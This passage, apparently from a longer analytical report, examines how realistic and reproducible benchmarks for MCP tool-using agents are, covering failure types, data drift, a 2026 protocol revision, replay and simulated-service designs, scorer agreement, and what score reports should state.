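Another possible explanation is that the automated diagnosis changed. Only 1.7% to 4.0% of failures by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model GLM-5.1 involve the wrong tool, compared with 6.6% to 14.1% for the other 17 models. Malformed parameters account for 11.6% to 13.9% of these three models' failures, compared with 2.7% to 9.5% for the others. Three companies could have made the same kind of progress at about the same time. Scale AI could also have diagnosed these three models later, with a different diagnosing model or different instructions, so that some failures moved from one type to another.

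Running the same version of the diagnosis on the failures of both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 would settle whether the causes changed. Until then, the fall in the total number of failures is much better established than the change in their causes. The analysis also does not cover the models that led MCP-Atlas in late 2026, such as Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5.1.

It is hard to tell from MCP-Atlas whether two of the problems from 2025 persisted into 2026. The benchmark gives each agent 6 to 37 tools directly, so it contains no retrieval errors. Its tasks are also shorter than MCPMark's, and its eleven failure types do not include context overflow. An agent built on a newer model may still fail to find a badly described tool among 527, or lose track of a detail after 50 turns, and neither failure would appear in these figures.

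## Realism against reproducibility

Anyone relying on a benchmark score needs to know whether the tasks resemble what people ask agents to do, and whether the same model would get the same score if someone reran the suite next month.

Realism and reproducibility sometimes conflict, as when the Leeds task uses a live weather service. MCPMark's database tasks achieve both, because they run on PostgreSQL, which companies also use, and every run starts from the same saved data. MCP-Bench's medical request that ends with a banana does badly on both, because it is implausible and its facts about the banana probably come from a website that could shut down.

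### What moves a score when the model stays the same

When a repeated tool call returns a different result, the most common cause is probably changed data. For *DynamicMCPBench*, researchers at ITMO University repeated the tool calls from 246 recorded runs, sampled from 100 live MCP servers, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls whose outcome they could classify, 33% returned exactly the same result as before and 67% returned something different. Only four calls (0.4%) failed because a tool's interface had changed or its data had gone.

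| Subject of the servers | Servers | Calls | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 10 | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 16 | 74 | 58% |
| Law and compliance | 27 | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 4 | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 3 | 47 | 19% |
| All, including subjects not shown | 113 | 938 | 33% |

Law servers made up 46% of the calls, and many came from a single publisher. Without them, the share of identical results would be about 38%. The paper does not report the time between the recording and the repeat, so the 33% can't be converted into a monthly rate of change.

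Requiring identical results is also a strict test. A search that returns the same ten articles in a new order counts as changed, although the answer to a task may be the same. Some of the law servers reproduced every result and others almost none. The servers that reproduced almost none may add something trivial to each response, such as the time of the request, but this is only a guess. The share of tasks whose right answer changed could therefore be much smaller than 67%.

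If a tenth of a benchmark's stored answers go out of date, a model that correctly completes half the tasks will score about 45%. A grader that looks up the current answer avoids this error.

Servers can also change or disappear. Mo and colleagues report that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs no longer work. The ITMO test found four broken calls, which suggests that MCP servers are much more durable. But ToolBench was older, and another 320 calls in the ITMO test failed for reasons the researchers could not identify. If all of those failures were permanent, 26% of the calls would be broken.

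A server can affect an agent's score even when it works properly. Switching to Klavis AI's servers for GitHub and Notion would have raised Claude Sonnet 4's overall success rate on MCPMark from 28.1% to 33.9%. An ordinary server update would usually change less than a switch to another company's product.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time, are another cause. In an early version of the ITMO test, nine of ten Wikipedia runs failed because the researchers' own parallel requests exceeded the limit. The researchers then sent each server only one request at a time. Two groups could get different scores for the same model just because one ran more tasks in parallel.

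Network failures can be harder to notice. The ITMO researchers used a language model to check each task as they built their benchmark. Under heavy load, the model's host sometimes returned an empty response marked as successful. The program counted these as rejections, and only 46% of the tasks passed. After the researchers changed the program to retry empty responses, 74% passed in the run they report. The same fault in a harness or an LLM judge would look like a failure by the model under test.

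### What the July 2026 protocol revision means for older servers

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake that established the protocol version and the features each supported. The new revision removes the handshake and puts this information in every request. A 2025 server requires the handshake, so a client that uses only the new method cannot communicate with it.

Whether a rerun works depends on the client's settings. The Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to its software kit for the TypeScript programming language, describes three:

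| Client setting | What happens with a server that supports only the 2025 protocol |
|---|---|
| Default | The client uses the old handshake and connects |
| Automatic | The client tries the new method, then falls back to the handshake |
| Fixed to the 2026 revision | The client refuses to connect |

A benchmark's old servers should therefore still work with a new harness, unless the harness's developer requires the new revision. An old harness is less certain to work with a new server, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows servers to support both old and new clients but does not require it.

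Protocol changes matter most for servers that someone else operates. A tester can keep running the 2025 version of a file or database server indefinitely. But MCPMark's GitHub tasks use a server that GitHub runs, and if GitHub dropped support for the old handshake, a harness from 2025 could no longer connect to it.

In automatic mode, the client has to distinguish an old server from one that is down. According to the Model Context Protocol kit's *Protocol versions* page, the client treats a local server that doesn't answer as an old one and tries the handshake, but reports a timeout if the server is remote. A harness should record the timeout as an outage and repeat the run later, because the model didn't cause the failure.

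The revision also retires some features, including one that lets a server request text from the client's language model. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, these features will keep working for at least twelve months. The four suites mainly test tools, so the retirements probably affect them little. Servers now return their lists of tools in a fixed order, which should make scores slightly more repeatable because the order no longer varies between runs.

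### Where the four suites stand

| Suite | Closest to real use | Furthest from real use | What could change the score next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | Everyday requests and a wide choice of tools | No private accounts | News, prices and other live data |
| MCP-Universe | Well-known services with real accounts | Few tasks that change anything | Live data and changes to the services |
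| MCP-Bench | Loosely worded requests | Some forced combinations of servers | Live data on many of its servers |
| MCPMark | Edits to workspaces full of existing material | Long, exact instructions | Changes at GitHub and Notion |

MCPMark's scores are probably the easiest to repeat, because 76 of its 127 tasks run almost entirely on the tester's machine. MCP-Universe's are probably the hardest, since 212 of its 231 tasks rely on a live service or website. Testing either guess would require rerunning an unchanged model with the same harness several months later, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

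The suites are harder to rank by realism because each is realistic in a different way. A person who wants help with shopping would learn more from LiveMCPBench, while a company that wants an agent to maintain its repositories would learn more from MCPMark.

Each suite's way of coping with change also has a cost. MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators keep the right answer current, but they do not keep the difficulty constant. In the task about Hugging Face's "diffusers" repositories, suppose that there are five of them and an agent counts the bug reports in each one correctly 95% of the time. It will get all five right 77% of the time. If Hugging Face adds three more, this falls to 66%. The evaluator would grade both runs correctly, but the score would fall without any change in the agent. (The numbers are invented.)

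LiveMCPBench's package requires no API keys, so it excludes nearly all work in private accounts. The data its servers fetch still changes.

MCPMark's prepared states limit how many servers it can cover, because each service needs its own content, tasks and reset procedure. MCPMark has about 25 tasks per service, and each task took experts three to five hours. At that rate, covering 70 servers as thoroughly would take between 5,300 and 8,900 hours. Two designs from 2026 try to avoid this work, one by replaying recorded runs and the other by simulating private accounts.

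### DynamicMCPBench: tasks from recorded runs

DynamicMCPBench is a program for making benchmarks, and other groups can use it on their own servers. The ITMO researchers used it to build 1,845 tasks on 121 live servers. It makes a task in four steps:

1. A language model reads a server's tool descriptions and proposes goals that a user might have.
2. An agent pursues one of the goals on the live server, and the program records its calls and their results.
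3. If the agent succeeds, a model from a different company or family turns the recording into a vague request and a set of checkpoints.
4. The program checks that the recorded run itself meets the checkpoints, and discards the task if it does not.

One kind of checkpoint requires the agent to call a certain tool, or a listed equivalent, with suitable arguments. The other requires a certain value to appear in the results. A task can also specify the order of steps that depend on one another and list forbidden actions, such as deleting the wrong record. The researchers call this "scoring effects" because the agent can take any route that produces those effects.

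One request is for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, including a year of share prices. The recorded agent got the prices with the `download` tool. The checkpoint also accepts `get_price_history`, which does the same job.

The researchers test each model against the recording instead of the live servers. The harness compares each call the model makes with the recorded calls and returns the stored result if one is similar enough. Every model therefore gets the same data, even if the live servers have since changed.

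The drawback of replay is that a recording contains only what the first agent did, so a call with no match returns an error. The recording for the share-price task has no `get_price_history` call, so an agent that chose that tool would apparently get an error even though the checkpoint accepts it. The researchers acknowledge that a completely new route fails under replay. They kept replay because live tests would make a model's score depend on the day it ran.

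The evaluation covered 24 models on 750 of the tasks, with 50 in each of 15 categories. Each model attempted each task three times and had to pass all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and the worst solved 7.2%. Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate fell from 39% on tasks that need one or two dependent calls to 13% on those that need five or more.

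Some of these failures come from the scorer. People checked the runs of one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and gave 975 verdicts:

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: success | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer: failure | 230 | 231 |

When the scorer passes a run, people nearly always agree, but they would also have passed half of the runs it failed. They judged the model successful in 74% of runs, compared with 53% for the scorer. Cohen's kappa between the scorer and people is about 0.46, similar to the figure for LiveMCPBench's LLM judge. The abstract of *DynamicMCPBench* reports a higher agreement of 0.76, but that number measures how well the annotators agreed with one another about the scorer.

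The researchers describe their scores as lower bounds for this reason. The ranking could also be affected, since they checked only one model and the scorer may be stricter with others, especially those that often take unusual routes.

Two other details make the tasks harder than they should be. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the recorded run fails at least one checkpoint, because the researchers wrote some tasks before they introduced the check in step 4. Excluding these tasks raises every model's score by about six points and leaves the ranking unchanged. The scorer also sometimes requires particular words. In the share-price example, the agent's final message has to contain "fundamentals" and "balance sheet", although the researchers write that they never grade the final answer. Missing values of this general kind make up 49% of all unmet checkpoints, though many are probably real failures.

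Replay makes the test much more repeatable, but the requests are no more realistic, because a language model invents them from the available tools, as in MCP-Bench. Only 12% of the tasks change anything, because any server that can write needs a sandbox.

### MCP-Persona: simulated private accounts

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers the work that LiveMCPBench leaves out. Its 173 tasks involve messages, calendars, notes and social media, on services such as Slack, Instagram, Gmail and Lark (an office platform with chat and calendars). Testing on real accounts would expose private data, and every research group would have to set up its own accounts. The researchers therefore wrote programs that imitate 12 of these services.

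The researchers started with the real MCP servers and test accounts. For each tool, people wrote calls that work. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field or giving two contradictory arguments. The researchers sent all the calls to the real server and saved its responses. From these examples, a language model wrote Python code that behaves like the tool, including its error messages.

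Each service has a tree of invented user data for the simulated tools to act on, though some of the text comes from real public posts with names removed. In Lark, for instance, a user has calendars and a calendar has events. When an agent creates an event, the code adds it to the tree, where later calls can find it.

To write the tasks, the researchers chained tools together, had a language model turn each chain into a request, and removed details that a person would leave out. Human annotators then corrected the results. In one task, the user is ill and wants to send "my supervisor, Song Ke" a polite request for leave. The user does not name the app. The agent should find Song Ke in Lark, but one agent made up a recipient on a different messaging service and stopped. A benchmark without accounts could hardly test for this mistake.

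Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, with 38.7% of the checkpoint marks, followed by GPT-5 with 37.0%. Claude earned more than 80% of the marks on only 18 of the 173 tasks, and GPT-5 on only 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.9%, well below the much older GPT-4o at 25.6%, so the harness may have suited Gemini badly.

A simulation is useful only if it behaves like the real service. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this with 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded and half failed. They gave the simulator the same starting data and checked whether each call had the same outcome:

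| Simulator written from | Same outcome as the real server | Valid calls wrongly rejected | Invalid calls wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 29 of 50 | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Documentation and recorded responses | 47 of 50 | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The recorded responses clearly help, but with only 50 calls, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Small errors also accumulate over a task. One of the paper's Lark tasks takes seven calls. If the simulator wrongly rejected 8% of valid calls, 44% of correct runs would include at least one false error, though an agent could recover from some of these.

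The test covers only one of the 12 simulated services, so the simulations of others, such as Instagram or Gmail, may be better or worse. It also checks the tools but not the invented users, whose calendars and messages may be tidier than real people's. The paper does not specify whether the 50 calls were among those used to write the code. If they were, the result would be too favourable.

GPT-4o judges most of the checkpoints. On GPT-5's runs, it agreed with people on 888 of 970 checkpoints (91.5%). The simulated services should give the same results next year, but some tasks also use information servers, such as a map service, that appear to be live, so the answers to those parts can still go out of date. (The paper gives a total of 24 servers but lists only 21.) As Slack and Lark change, their simulated copies will become less realistic unless someone records the real servers again.

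### Do the servers match what agents are used for?

Users learn little from a benchmark that copies a server perfectly if they have no reason to use that server. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the best available data on what people install. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and had a language model sort them by the kind of work they support. The data also include monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from November 2024 to February 2026.

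| Kind of work | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Science and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | Under 1% |

By this measure, MCPMark's servers are the most typical. Files, databases, GitHub and the browser account for 99 of its 127 tasks. Only three of MCP-Bench's 28 servers are for software development, and LiveMCPBench, which covers everyday subjects, has no software category. In MCP-Universe, 33 of the 231 tasks involve repository management.

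Stein also separates tools that read, tools that analyse and tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. In MCP-Universe, 23% of the tasks mainly make or change something, and in DynamicMCPBench only 12% change anything. Suites that mostly test lookups may have been fairly typical of MCP use when it was new, but they have become less typical since.

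Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. They count installations, not tool calls, so Stein has to assume that each installation uses every tool on the server once. They also miss the ready-made connectors in chat programs, which people who do not write software are more likely to use. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses of servers, including remote ones, IT tools had a share of 80%, compared with 90% in the download data. Downloads also do not show whether someone uses a browser tool to test a website or to book a holiday.

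It would also be a mistake to make 90% of every suite about software. Researchers already have many coding benchmarks, and a suite on travel or medicine is useful to people who want agents for that work. The problem is the overall score, which weights each domain by how many tasks the researchers happened to write for it. GPT-5 scored 43.7% overall on MCP-Universe, but 30.3% on repositories and 67.5% on finance. A company whose work was 90% repositories and 10% finance would expect about 34%. Readers can do this calculation for their own mix of work if they have a separate score for each domain.

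### What a report of a score must state

Since so many things can change a score, a bare percentage is not repeatable. These are the details another group would need, with an example of how much each one has mattered:

| Detail | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Versions of the servers and the protocol | Claude Sonnet 4 passed 16.3% of MCPMark's GitHub runs with one server and 31.5% with another |
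| Dates of the runs and the grading | Two-thirds of repeated calls in the ITMO test returned a different result |
| Harness, with its limits and retries | GPT-OSS-120B scored 11.3% and 31.2% on MCP-Universe in two harnesses |
| Tools the agent could see, and how | A Qwen model passed 54.0% of 150 tasks with a short list of tools and 30.7% when a search chose eight from 1,168 |
| Grader, including the judge's version | GPT-4.1 Mini scored 44.2% and 31.6% on LiveMCPBench with two judges |
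| Number of runs, and how many must pass | Qwen3.7-Max passed 58.9% of single attempts but solved only 51.2% of tasks three times out of three |

The Qwen model's result comes from an additional experiment in *DynamicMCPBench*. When the search failed to return the tools a task needed, only one attempt in 1,905 passed across four models. The researchers conclude that a pass rate means little unless the report also describes how the agent got its tools.

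Testers can easily state the version of a server on their own machine, but when GitHub or another company runs the server, they cannot choose the version and may not know it. Giving the date of the test partly makes up for this. It would be better to save the server's reply to `tools/list` as well, because it records exactly which tool descriptions the model received. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol should help, since it recommends that servers identify themselves in every result.

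Researchers can also publish the full trajectory and verdict for each run, so that others can find grading mistakes or apply a stricter rule without running any model again. This works even after a service has closed, whereas a new run would need the service or a good copy of it. The ITMO group released its verdicts, its recorded runs and the scripts that produce its tables from them.
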